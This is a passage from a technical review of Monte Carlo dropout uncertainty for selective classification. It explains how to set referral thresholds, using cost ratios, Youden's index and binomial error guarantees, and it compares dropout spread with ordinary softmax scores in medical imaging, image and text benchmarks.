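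A follow-up considers users who want to limit both errors and regret. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the best score for this purpose is a weighted sum of the two kinds of uncertainty:

(1 − λ) × label noise + λ × model uncertainty

with λ between ½ and 1. A weight of ½ ranks inputs by their total uncertainty, and a weight of 1 ranks them by regret alone. For two classes and squared error, substituting the variance split from the section on small deviations turns the score into

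(1 − λ) p̄(1 − p̄) + (2λ − 1) s²

This rule combines the mean with the spread and, unlike the ratio, has a clear purpose. With λ = 0.75, the scores are 0.023 for A, 0.039 for B and 0.062 for C, so the rule accepts A first and C last. C moves ahead of B once λ exceeds about 0.86, but it overtakes A only above 0.99. Ranking C ahead of A, as the ratio rule does, therefore suits only someone who cares almost only about regret.

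The theorem assumes that the user knows the true label noise and model uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues tested how well estimates of the two work instead, using fourteen methods, including Monte Carlo dropout. Several people had labelled each image in their datasets (about fifty in a version of the CIFAR-10 test set), and the distribution of these labels was used in place of the true probabilities. In most of the datasets, largely the same inputs had high expected loss and high regret, so a single score was nearly optimal for every λ. In the two datasets where these inputs clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates typically came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone, even though they chose the weights on the test images, which favours the sum.

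## Choosing the threshold

No value of θ is right for every classifier. The spread depends on the dropout rate, on which layers have dropout and on how close the mean prediction is to 0 or 1, so the same value can be large for one network and small for another. The best threshold also depends on how often the network is wrong, how much harm an error does and how many cases people have time to check. Published thresholds vary widely as a result. Rizve and colleagues accepted positive pseudo-labels only up to a spread of 0.05, while a prostate cancer study described below accepted diagnoses up to 0.22.

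To choose θ, a developer needs labelled examples that the network has not trained on. The constructed validation set in the table has 100 of them. The network classifies 90 correctly and 10 wrongly, and the developer considers three thresholds.

| θ | Wrong predictions set aside | Right predictions set aside | Coverage | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 55% | 1.8% (1 of 55) |
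| 0.10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 84% | 3.6% (3 of 84) |
| 0.15 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 94% | 6.4% (6 of 94) |
| No threshold | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |

A developer who wants an error rate of at most 2% among accepted cases has to choose a threshold of 0.05 and refer 45 of the 100 cases. Developers with other aims would choose 0.10 or 0.15.

### Limits set by hand

The simplest method is to try several limits on the spread and keep one whose results look good. Lodes and Schiendorfer did this in *Certainty Groups* for networks that detect faults in machines. They computed the spread from dropout passes and adjusted the limit until every accepted validation prediction was right. On sensor readings from a car subsystem, they accepted 45.3% of the test data with an accuracy of 99.66%, or two errors in about 600 predictions. On artificial maintenance records, they accepted 26.3% with no errors. When they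 aimed for about 98% accuracy instead, they accepted 75.6% of the car data and 50.6% of the maintenance data, and test accuracy was close to 98% on both.

The thresholds chosen on validation data also worked well on test data, but Lodes and Schiendorfer acknowledge that a perfect validation result did not ensure a perfect test result. If 300 accepted validation predictions are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

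The separate test data matter because a developer who tries many limits and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, had no such data. They classified 2,303 MRI images from 410 patients, with 50 dropout passes per image, and turned the spread into a confidence score:

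C = 1 − s² / 0.25

They accepted a diagnosis if C was at least 0.8, which corresponds to a spread of at most 0.224. Because of the ceiling on s, a prediction with a mean above 0.947 always passes. They write that "repeated experiments" showed 0.8 to give the best balance, but they don't say which images they used. Their results pool the held-out predictions from five rounds of training, so they may well have tuned the threshold on the same predictions they used to evaluate it.

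The rule accepted 80.8% of the images, and accuracy on these was 94.6%, compared with 79.3% on all images. Hao and colleagues compare the 94.6% with a senior radiologist's 90.8%, but the radiologist read every image, including the fifth that the rule set aside. Only 65 of the 442 set-aside predictions were right, and the errors went in both directions. This is strange, because when passes disagree about two classes, one would expect the prediction to be right only slightly more than half the time. Since there were only two classes, reversing all 442 predictions would have made 85% of them right and brought accuracy on all images to 92.8% without any referrals. The result needs confirmation on new patients before anyone adopts the limit.

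### A target coverage

If a clinic's staff can check 16 of every 100 cases, the user can sort the spreads and set θ just above the 84th smallest. In the constructed set, this gives θ = 0.10. The method needs no labels, so the user can repeat it whenever new inputs arrive. It keeps the workload steady but does not control the error among accepted predictions.

A developer with labeled data can instead choose the threshold to catch a set share of errors. Shen and colleagues chose limits on the ratio of score to spread that caught more than 30% of the wrong predictions in the validation data while keeping as many correct ones as possible.

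In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) set aside fixed percentages of their most uncertain cases. Their network used images of lymph nodes to distinguish follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from a harmless enlargement that looks similar. When they excluded the 10% of slides with the highest dropout variance, the network could detect every lymphoma with about 2% false alarms. To reach perfect accuracy, they had to set aside 36% of the slides when both classes shared one threshold, but only 23% when each class had its own. Separate thresholds helped because lymphoma predictions tended to have smaller spreads than predictions of the harmless condition. Syrykh and colleagues found both percentages in hindsight, by removing slides until no errors remained.

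A threshold that gives the desired coverage in one hospital may not do so in another. Syrykh and colleagues also trained networks only on slides from their own centre. A variance limit of 0.03 (a spread of about 0.17) set aside no more than 10% of the centre's own slides but more than half of the slides from elsewhere. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the network ranks a random slide of one class above a random slide of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was between 0.63 and 0.69 on all the outside slides, and performance was just as poor on the half with the lowest variance. Raising the limit to restore 90% coverage would have let through many more bad predictions.

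### Youden's index

Medical researchers often choose the threshold of a diagnostic test by Youden's index, and the same calculation works if the "disease" is a wrong prediction and a high spread is a positive test. Sensitivity is then the share of wrong predictions that the threshold sets aside, and specificity is the share of right predictions that it accepts:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

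Youden's index, J, is 1 for a threshold that separates correct from incorrect predictions perfectly, and 0 for one that sets aside the same share of both. In the constructed set, J is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.50 at θ = 0.05, 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.60 at 0.10, and 0.40 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.38 at 0.15. By this measure, 0.10 is the best of the three thresholds.

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, built a complete procedure around this index. Their network distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on digital images of tissue slides. A slide is too large for the network to process at once, so they cut each one into tiles 0.3 mm wide, typically about a thousand per slide. The procedure has four steps:

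1. Make 30 dropout passes on each tile and calculate its mean prediction and spread.
2. Discard every tile whose spread is not below a tile threshold, θ_tile.
3. Average the mean predictions of the remaining tiles to get the slide's prediction, and average their spreads to get the slide's spread.
4. Accept the slide's prediction if its spread is below a slide threshold, θ_slide.

Each threshold maximises Youden's index, θ_tile for errors on tiles and θ_slide for errors on slides.

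Finding the maximum requires knowing which predictions are right. If a developer uses the validation labels for this and then reports accuracy on the same data, information about the answers has leaked into the method. Dolezal and colleagues criticise several earlier pathology studies for choosing thresholds after seeing the uncertainties of the validation data. They avoided the problem with nested cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into parts and holds out each in turn to evaluate a network trained on the rest. Dolezal and colleagues used three parts. In each round, they divided the training data further into five, trained a network on four fifths and found the best thresholds on the remaining fifth. They then applied those thresholds to the part they had held out at the start.

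The five inner rounds produce five values for each threshold. Dolezal and colleagues kept the lowest θ_tile and the highest θ_slide, which makes the procedure strict about tiles and lenient about slides. A slide's spread is an average of tile spreads that are all below θ_tile, so it is also below θ_tile. If the highest θ_slide is above the lowest θ_tile, the slide threshold has no effect and the procedure accepts every slide. This may be why coverage reached 100% in some of their experiments. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* used the median of five such values instead, which depends less on one unusual round.

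In cross-validation on 941 slides, the AUC was 0.960 for networks without dropout passes and 0.981 for accepted predictions. The more important tests used slides from other sources, with thresholds fixed beforehand.

| Test data | Accuracy without passes or thresholds | Accuracy of accepted predictions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, several institutions (416 patients) | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100% |
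| Lung cancer, Mayo Clinic (186 patients) | 94.1% | 100% | 71–95% |
| Squamous cell cancers of other organs (700 slides) | 98.6% | 99.8% | 66.0% |
| Adenocarcinomas of other organs (2,456 slides) | 76.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% |

(The ranges in the first two rows cover networks trained on different numbers of slides, while the accuracies are for the network trained on all 941.)

These are large gains on data from institutions whose data were not used to choose the thresholds. But the accuracies in the second column come from a separate network that ran once on each tile and used all the tiles. The improvement from 85.3% to 97.5% therefore combines the effects of referring uncertain patients, discarding uncertain tiles and averaging over passes. A fairer baseline would be the dropout network's accuracy on all patients.

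The thresholds also remained effective under a kind of label noise. Dolezal and colleagues generated artificial images halfway between the two cancers and assembled them into slides with random labels. When such slides made up half of the data, the AUC of ordinary networks fell from 0.939 to 0.811. With thresholds, the AUC of accepted predictions stayed between 0.945 and 0.966, and the procedure accepted fewer than 1% of the artificial slides. In theory, the spread should not respond to label noise. It probably did here because the mean predictions for ambiguous images lie near 0.5, where the sigmoid compresses differences between passes the least.

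Thresholds helped less when one type of cancer was rare. When slides of the two types were in a ratio of three to one, accepted predictions were still better than those of ordinary networks if the dataset had at least 200 slides. At ten to one, there was no improvement. Dolezal and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance or the small number of examples caused this. Even the largest ten-to-one dataset had only 26 slides of the rarer type for both training and choosing thresholds.

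The procedure should have set aside all 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither adenocarcinomas nor squamous cell carcinomas, because the network had no correct label for them. It set aside 78.5% and accepted the other 862, labelling 450 as adenocarcinoma and 412 as squamous cell carcinoma. Choosing the thresholds with Youden's index could not have prevented this, because the examples used to choose them included no such tumours.

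The pathology software *Slideflow* now includes the procedure, so other researchers can apply it easily. But some have adopted only part of it. Tran, Zeevi and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion*, cite Dolezal and colleagues as the model for their approach. Their network predicts from a CT scan whether a brain haemorrhage will grow. They made 100 dropout passes per patient but measured uncertainty by entropy, and they chose the cutoff on the test patients. They excluded patients one at a time, starting with the one whose prediction was most uncertain, and stopped as soon as the AUC, the accuracy or the share of patients whose haemorrhage grew fell below its initial value.

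For predicting growth of at least 6 mL, this excluded 8 of the 159 test patients, and the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.81. For growth of at least 3 mL, it excluded 16 patients, and the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.80. Because the stopping rule guards against a falling AUC, these gains are weak evidence that the cutoff would help new patients. Another problem with the 3 mL result is that the share of correct predictions fell from 82% to 61% among patients whose haemorrhage did not grow by that much. Excluding 16 patients cannot account for such a fall, so the predictions for the remaining patients must also have changed.

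### Costs

Youden's index makes an implicit judgement about how bad an error is. To make that judgement explicit, a user can assign a penalty to each outcome and choose the threshold with the lowest total. If each referral has a penalty of 1, each accepted error a penalty of c, and each accepted correct prediction a penalty of 0, the total for the constructed set is the number of referrals plus c times the number of accepted errors.

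| θ | Referrals | Accepted errors | Total if c = 20 | Total if c = 5 | Total if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 1 | **65** | 50 | 47 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 3 | 76 | **31** | 22 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 6 | 126 | 36 | **18** |

The best threshold is 0.05 if an accepted error is 20 times as bad as a referral, 0.10 if it is 5 times as bad, and 0.15 if it is twice as bad.

These choices depend on the predictions that each step adds. Raising θ from 0.05 to 0.10 accepts 29 more predictions, of which 2 are wrong. That is 14.5 fewer referrals for each additional error, so the step is worthwhile if c is below 14.5. Raising θ again to 0.15 accepts 10 more predictions, of which 3 are wrong, and is worthwhile only if c is below 3.3. In general, accepting another group of predictions is worthwhile if their error rate is below 1/c. The average error rate among all accepted predictions can be misleading,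 because at θ = 0.15 it is only 6.4% even though 30% of the ten predictions added in that step are wrong.

The user does not need to know c precisely, because any value between 3.3 and 14.5 leads to a threshold of 0.10. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes the more general point that a rough idea of which error matters more can be enough. If c is below 1.5, the user should do without a threshold, because it is then better to accept even the six predictions with the largest spreads, four of which are wrong, than to refer them.

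Smits's main result is that Youden's index contains a cost ratio of its own, which depends on how common the disease is. If P is the share of patients who are ill, the index treats one missed patient as equal to (1 − P)/P false alarms. Translated to the present problem, P is the network's error rate before any referrals. Since a wrong prediction also costs 1 to refer, the ratio implied by the index is

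c = 1 / P

In the constructed set P is 0.10, so Youden's index gives an accepted error ten times the weight of a referral. The totals for c = 10 are 55, 46 and 66, and the lowest is again at the threshold of 0.10. If a better network made errors on only 1% of inputs, the index would give each accepted error the weight of 100 referrals, though the harm to the patient would be the same. Smits gives the example of lung cancer, which is rarer in women than in men, and an oncologist would hardly regard a missed case as worse in women for that reason.

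The implied ratio can happen to be suitable. Smits notes that screening for a rare disease should miss few cases and that a false alarm often leads only to a visit to the doctor, both of which fit the high ratio. He objects to using the index by default. A developer who has used it can at least calculate 1/P and judge whether the result is reasonable.

### A guaranteed error rate

When costs are hard to agree on, a hospital may prefer to set a maximum error rate for accepted predictions and then accept as many as possible within that limit. With a limit of 2%, the constructed set leads to θ = 0.05, where 1 of 55 accepted predictions is wrong (1.8%). But one more error among the 55 would have raised the rate to 3.6%.

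In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated sets of 200 labelled examples and chose the loosest threshold whose observed error was within a 5% limit. On fresh data, the true error exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of the trials, depending on how common errors were. This happened so often because the loosest threshold that passes is often one where the sample happened to contain fewer errors than the true rate would predict.

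Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an algorithm that allows for this uncertainty. It accepts any score that ranks predictions by certainty, including the spread. The user supplies m labelled examples, a target error r and a small probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the examples from the largest spread to the smallest.
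2. Set θ at the middle of the list, so that it accepts the half with the smallest spreads.
3. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k, and calculate an upper bound b on the true accepted error.
4. If b is below r, move θ halfway towards accepting everything. Otherwise move it halfway towards accepting nothing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has tried ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds, and return the last threshold with its bound.

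With 100 examples, the search tries seven thresholds. The first accepts 50 examples, and the second accepts 75 or 25, depending on the first bound.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors in n independent predictions. For a single threshold fixed in advance, b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

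(1 − b)^n + n b (1 − b)^(n−1) + … + (n choose k) b^k (1 − b)^(n−k) = δ

If the true error rate were higher than b, a sample with so few errors would be even less likely. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra, calls this the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 1 error in 55 and δ = 0.05, the equation is

(1 − b)^55 + 55 b (1 − b)^54 = 0.05

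and b is about 0.084. A developer who had fixed θ at 0.05 before seeing the validation set could therefore guarantee only an accepted error below about 8.4%, at 95% confidence, although the observed error is 1.8%. For θ = 0.10, with 3 errors in 84, the bound is 9.0%. So in a set this small, the stricter threshold refers 29 more cases and hardly improves the guarantee.

Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 2% would take far more data. The developer would need 149 accepted predictions even if none were wrong, and roughly 16,000 if the observed error rate stayed at 1.8%.

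Searching for the threshold weakens the guarantee further, because each threshold tried is another chance for a bound to fail. Geifman and El-Yaniv compensate by replacing δ in the equation with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. With 100 examples, a δ of 0.05 becomes 0.05/7, and the bound for 1 error in 55 rises from 8.4% to about 12%.

However, their proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while the search picks each new threshold after seeing the errors at the last one. Dividing δ by seven accounts for the thresholds the search tried, but not for others it might have tried if the errors had been different. Zhou and Wang more cautiously divide δ by the total number of candidate thresholds. With 100 candidates, the bound in the example would be about 17%.

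Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with the ordinary score, which did at least as well as the dropout variance in their comparison. For CIFAR-10, they set δ = 0.001 and used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Target error | Test error | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
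| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet, correct class among the top five | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

The test error stayed below the target in every experiment they report, but their bounds appear to be too low for such a small δ. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted about 3,900 of the images used to choose it, of which about 31 (0.79%) were misclassified. The equation gives a bound of about 1.5% for these figures, not the 0.99% that they report. Even for a single fixed threshold, a bound of 0.99% corresponds to a δ of about 12%. By the same calculation, the bound in their best-known result, a 2% error on ImageNet guaranteed with 99.9% probability, should be about 2.3%. This doesn't affect the algorithm, but anyone who needs the guarantee would need to recalculate the bounds.

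The exact binomial bound matters when labelled examples are scarce. Some methods instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but gives a looser bound. In Zhou and Wang's setting, with 200 examples and δ = 0.1, the exact bound can guarantee an error rate of at most 5% after 149 accepted predictions without a mistake. Hoeffding's inequality would need 1,520, more than seven times the size of the set.

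*Learn then Test* (2021) extends the idea to other kinds of error and treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. For classifiers that may abstain, it also uses the exact binomial calculation and takes its candidates from a fixed grid. These candidates do not depend on the labels, which avoids the gap in Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a small example of such a grid. Gogulapati trained one network on CIFAR-10, took 21 candidate thresholds for each of five scores from a separate set of images, and corrected δ for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With the ordinary score and a 5% target, the guaranteed threshold accepted 70.8% of the test images when he used 250 labelled examples to choose it, 80.4% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000.

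Even with 1,000 examples, the guarantee led to a stricter threshold than necessary. The error among accepted test images was 2.1%, well below the 5% the user would tolerate. A looser threshold, which accepted 93.7% of the images, had an error of 4.4% and would also have met the target, but 1,000 examples were too few to rule out an error above 5%. Part of the extra strictness comes from correcting for 315 combinations, so a developer who compares fewer options in advance would reject fewer images unnecessarily.

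These guarantees also hold for spreads computed from a limited number of passes, provided that the labelled examples and the later inputs use the same number of passes and the same dropout rate. The sampling error of s then affects both in the same way, so the bound already accounts for it. For example, a threshold chosen with 100 passes has no guarantee if later inputs use only 10.

### The assumption about future data

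Except for a coverage target that the user keeps updating, all of these methods assume that future inputs resemble the examples used to choose θ. The guaranteed error rate holds only if the examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

Medical images often violate the independence assumption. The prostate study had 2,303 images but only 410 patients, and predictions for images from the same patient probably tend to be right or wrong together. A binomial bound that counted every image as a separate trial would be too low. A developer can avoid this by making one prediction per patient and counting patients.

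A difference in distribution between the labelled examples and the test data is harder to deal with. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. They chose thresholds with the exact bound, allowing a 10% chance of failure. When the labelled examples and the test data both included all six groups, the true error exceeded the target in at most 1% of trials. When they chose the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three, the true error exceeded a 10% target in 27% of trials and a 20% target in 30%.

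They found the same pattern in a detector of AI-generated images, where the groups were seven image generators. With a 20% target, the guarantee never failed when the unseen generators included at most one of the three hardest to detect. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. The bound limits the average error over the mixture of groups in the labelled examples, so it is not guaranteed to hold if the hardest groups become more common.

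The study by Dolezal and colleagues included tumours for which neither class was correct, which allows a rough calculation of how such slides affect the error rate. Suppose a laboratory receives 900 slides of the two lung cancers, and the procedure accepts three quarters of them with an accuracy of 97.5%. That gives 675 accepted slides and about 17 errors. If 100 slides of other tumours also arrive and the procedure accepts 21.5% of them, that adds about 21 errors. The error rate among accepted slides rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, although neither the network nor the threshold has changed.

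One precaution is to choose a separate threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In Zhou and Wang's simulation with a 10% target, this reduced failures from 27% to 1% of trials, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. This precaution also provides no formal guarantee for groups missing from the examples. Labelling new examples from the place where the classifier will work may preserve more coverage. In Gogulapati's experiment, 250 labelled examples were enough to guarantee at most 5% error while accepting 71% of the images.

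## Whether low spread picks out correct predictions

A threshold on the spread only helps if wrong predictions tend to have larger spreads than right ones. Researchers can check this without choosing a threshold:

1. Run the network on labelled test inputs and give each prediction a score, such as its spread.
2. Sort the predictions from the most to the least certain.
3. Drop the least certain ones step by step, and plot the error rate among the rest against coverage.

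Two hypothetical rankings serve as reference points for the plot. Dropping predictions in random order leaves the error rate unchanged on average, while dropping them in a perfect order removes every wrong prediction before any correct one. The table shows both for the constructed validation set from the previous section, in which 10 of 100 predictions are wrong.

| Coverage | Error, random dropping | Error, ranked by spread | Error, perfect ranking |
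|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 94% | 10% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| 84% | 10% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 55% | 10% | 1.8% | 0% |

Beating random dropping is not enough to justify the method, because the ordinary score usually does that too and takes one run of the network instead of 30 or 100. The ordinary score is therefore the most important baseline.

As with the pseudo-labels, the comparison has to be made at equal coverage on new inputs. A threshold set on the training data may accept a different share of new inputs. In *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), a threshold on the ordinary score that accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images accepted only 68% of the test images.

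### Referring doubtful eye photographs

The best-known result in favour of the spread comes from Leibig and colleagues. They used retinal photographs from a Kaggle competition. Doctors had graded the photographs into five stages of diabetic eye disease. There were 35,126 images for training and 53,576 for testing, and about 73% showed no disease. They trained one network to detect any disease and another to detect only moderate or worse disease. Both networks used 20% dropout after every convolutional layer.

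The network for mild disease labelled about 87% of the test images correctly. When Leibig and colleagues referred the 20% with the largest spreads, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. Per 100 images, there were roughly 13 errors before referral and 8 among the 80 accepted. The 20 referred images therefore contained about 5 errors and 15 correct predictions. This was better than referring 20 images at random, which would have caught between 2 and 3 errors on average, but most of the errors were still among the accepted images.

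Accuracy depends on the probability cut-off for calling an image "diseased", so they also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random diseased image gets a higher probability of disease than a random healthy one. The table also includes Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 images, and JFnet, a network that did well in the competition. JFnet has dropout only among its last layers and takes images of both of a patient's eyes as input.

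| Network and test images | Disease to detect | AUC, no referral | AUC, 10% referred | AUC, 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout, Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.918 |
| Dropout throughout, Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Dropout throughout, Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Dropout throughout, Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.978 |
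| JFnet, Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| JFnet, Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.956 |

Referral helped in every case, including on images from a collection not used to train the networks, but the gains were modest. For mild disease, the first network reached 0.918 only by referring 30% of the Kaggle images, while JFnet reached 0.911 without referring any.

Images with large spreads were often borderline cases. At the highest spreads, most came from the two disease stages on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased". Leibig and colleagues also looked at patients whose two eyes had different labels, whom a doctor would probably want to examine again anyway. With a threshold of 0.2, these patients accounted for about 8% of accepted images and nearly 20% of referred ones.

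The ordinary score, the entropy of a single run without dropout, did much worse. For mild disease on the Kaggle images, using it to refer up to about 30% of cases gave a lower AUC on the remaining cases than referring cases at random.

A badly scaled score can do worse than random referral. Suppose a network classifies 100 healthy and 100 diseased images, giving 50 of the diseased images a 0.6 probability of disease and all the other images 0.05. The AUC is 0.75, because half of the diseased images rank above every healthy one and the rest tie with them. The 50 diseased images that the network correctly detected have the probabilities closest to 0.5. Referring them leaves 150 images with identical scores and an AUC of 0.5, whereas random referral would leave the AUC at about 0.75.

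Leibig and colleagues also blame miscalibrated scores. Dropout may have contributed, because switching it off and rescaling the weights only approximates the average over all masks, and the errors could build up in a network with dropout after every convolutional layer. In JFnet, where dropout comes only near the end, the ordinary score worked as a measure of uncertainty. The spread therefore showed its clearest advantage in a network where the ordinary score was an unusually weak baseline.

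### The spread or the average

Repeated passes produce both a mean prediction and a spread, and either could explain the improvement. The same is true of the lung cancer results of Dolezal and colleagues. Ranking the predictions by the mean alone can separate the two explanations. Leibig and colleagues did this using the entropy of the mean prediction, which performed about as well as the spread. They conclude that Bayesian methods were necessary for their results. That is fair for the networks with dropout throughout, since both scores require repeated passes, but it doesn't show that the spread added any information beyond the mean.

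A regularity that Grefsrud and colleagues found with their artificial two-class data suggests why the two scores perform so similarly. For all six methods they compared, the spread approximately followed

s ≈ k √( p̄(1 − p̄) )

with a value of k that depended on the method. If k were the same for every input to a network, then the spread, the entropy of the mean and the mean's distance from 0.5 would all sort the predictions in exactly the same order. The passes would still disagree, but the amount of disagreement would follow from the mean.

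Inputs A and B from the earlier examples are exceptions to this pattern. Both have a mean of 0.90, but k is 0.12 for A and 0.60 for B. The spread can pick out correct predictions better than the mean only if a network produces many such pairs and is wrong more often on the input with the larger spread.

Grefsrud and colleagues did not measure accepted error, and their inputs had only two features, so results could differ for photographs. However, Leibig and colleagues also found that the mean and the standard deviation led to similar judgements about retina images. The entropy of the mean did better than the variances in Toure and Stephens's dropout network.

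### Near ties on small images and a loss on ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) compared the ordinary score with the variance of the predicted class's output over dropout passes. Both scores ranked the predictions of the same VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, so any difference came from the ranking alone. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores gave nearly identical curves of error against coverage. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the ordinary score was far better. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the ordinary score and more than 20% with the dropout variance.

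Two years later, Geifman and El-Yaniv repeated the comparison on three datasets with 100 passes and a dropout rate of 50%. They also tested SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that learns which inputs to accept at a chosen coverage. The table gives the error rates among accepted predictions.

| Test images | Coverage | Ordinary score | Dropout variance | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
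| CIFAR-10 (6.79% error without referral) | 90% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.43% |
| | 80% | 1.05% | 1.08% | 0.86% |
| House numbers (3.21%) | 90% | 0.89% | 0.90% | 0.82% |
| | 80% | 0.61% | 0.61% | 0.53% |
| Cats and dogs (3.58%) | 90% | 1.10% | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| | 80% | 0.68% | 0.55% | 0.35% |

Both standard scores are very good at finding errors. On CIFAR-10, setting aside the least certain fifth of the images removes about seven eighths of the errors. But the hundred passes do almost no better than a single run. Dropout has a visible advantage only on cats and dogs at 80% coverage, with about 22 errors instead of 27 among 4,000 accepted images.

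Geifman and El-Yaniv don't explain the loss on ImageNet. A plausible cause is that the softmax compresses differences between passes as much near a probability of 0 as near 1. A logit spread of 1 becomes a probability spread of roughly 0.09 at a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a small spread goes with a confident prediction. With 1,000 classes, the predicted class can have a probability of only 0.1. Its spread would then be as small as at 0.9, and a rule based on the spread would treat the two predictions alike, although the one at 0.1 is probably wrong.

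On this account, the spread of the predicted class becomes a bad score when the predicted class often has a low probability. CIFAR-100 has enough classes for this to happen, so the near tie there suggests that such predictions were rare in that network, though the study does not report how common they were. Another possible cause is that the passes varied only the last fully connected layer (in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before), but this was also true of the CIFAR networks.

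### Text classifiers

The ordinary score also works well on text. In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested two convolutional networks on five datasets, including film reviews and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. One network took its input from BERT, an early language model that represents each word in context, and the other from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. To save time, they applied dropout only at the final dropout layer and made 50 passes.

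One of their scores measures disagreement between passes, though they did not test the spread itself. Each pass predicts a class, and the score is the entropy of the shares of passes that predict each class. The table shows results for the newsgroup posts in macro F1, where higher is better. A topic's F1 score combines the share of its posts that the network labels correctly with the share of the network's labels for that topic that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the 20 topics.

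| Network and score | 100% coverage | 80% coverage | 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary score | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.974 |
| BERT, vote entropy | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.970 |
| BERT, mean of the passes | 0.859 | 0.923 | 0.949 |
| GloVe, ordinary score | 0.796 | 0.885 | 0.940 |
| GloVe, vote entropy | 0.797 | 0.886 | 0.942 |
| GloVe, mean of the passes | 0.797 | 0.867 | 0.896 |

Vote entropy and the ordinary score are nearly tied, and Holm and colleagues report that one or the other came first in most of their tests. The mean of the passes did poorly, which is odd because it should be close to the ordinary score for the same network. Their formula for the mean gives a probability for every class, and the main text does not explain how they turned these into a single number for ranking. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that counting votes is better than averaging probabilities.

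Tests to find a suitable number of passes showed that averaging only recovered the performance lost to dropout. With BERT, a single random pass had a macro F1 of 0.821, because dropout had removed useful units. Averaging 50 passes raised this to 0.859 and averaging 1,000 gave 0.857, while one run with dropout switched off gave 0.858.

Even with this limited use of dropout, Holm and colleagues found that the 50 passes took between 12 and about 270 times as long as the single run, depending on the dataset, and calculating the vote entropy took longer still. They acknowledge that dropout in more of the network might give better estimates of uncertainty. Among the examples here, the spread had a large advantage over the ordinary score only in the retina networks with dropout throughout. But the ordinary score was so poor in those networks that this result doesn't show whether more dropout makes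 the spread itself more informative.

### Tuning the dropout rate

Monte Carlo dropout might also do badly because developers choose the dropout rate for accuracy rather than for the quality of the uncertainty estimates. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) used three search algorithms to choose the dropout rates and layer sizes of small classifiers, and added the entropy of the passes to the training loss. In most tests, the classifiers' inputs were features from large pretrained image networks. The data were heart scans of patients with and without myocarditis (an inflammation of the heart muscle), photographs of cats and dogs, and measurements of breast tumours.

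They set predictions aside by the entropy of the mean and reported a measure called uncertainty accuracy:

uncertainty accuracy = (right predictions accepted + wrong predictions set aside) / all predictions

On the heart scans with ResNet-50 features, tuning raised this from 94.3% to between 98.2% and 98.5%. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 97.1% to between 98.3% and 98.6%. The selected dropout rates ranged from 12% to 51%, so no single rate suited every case.

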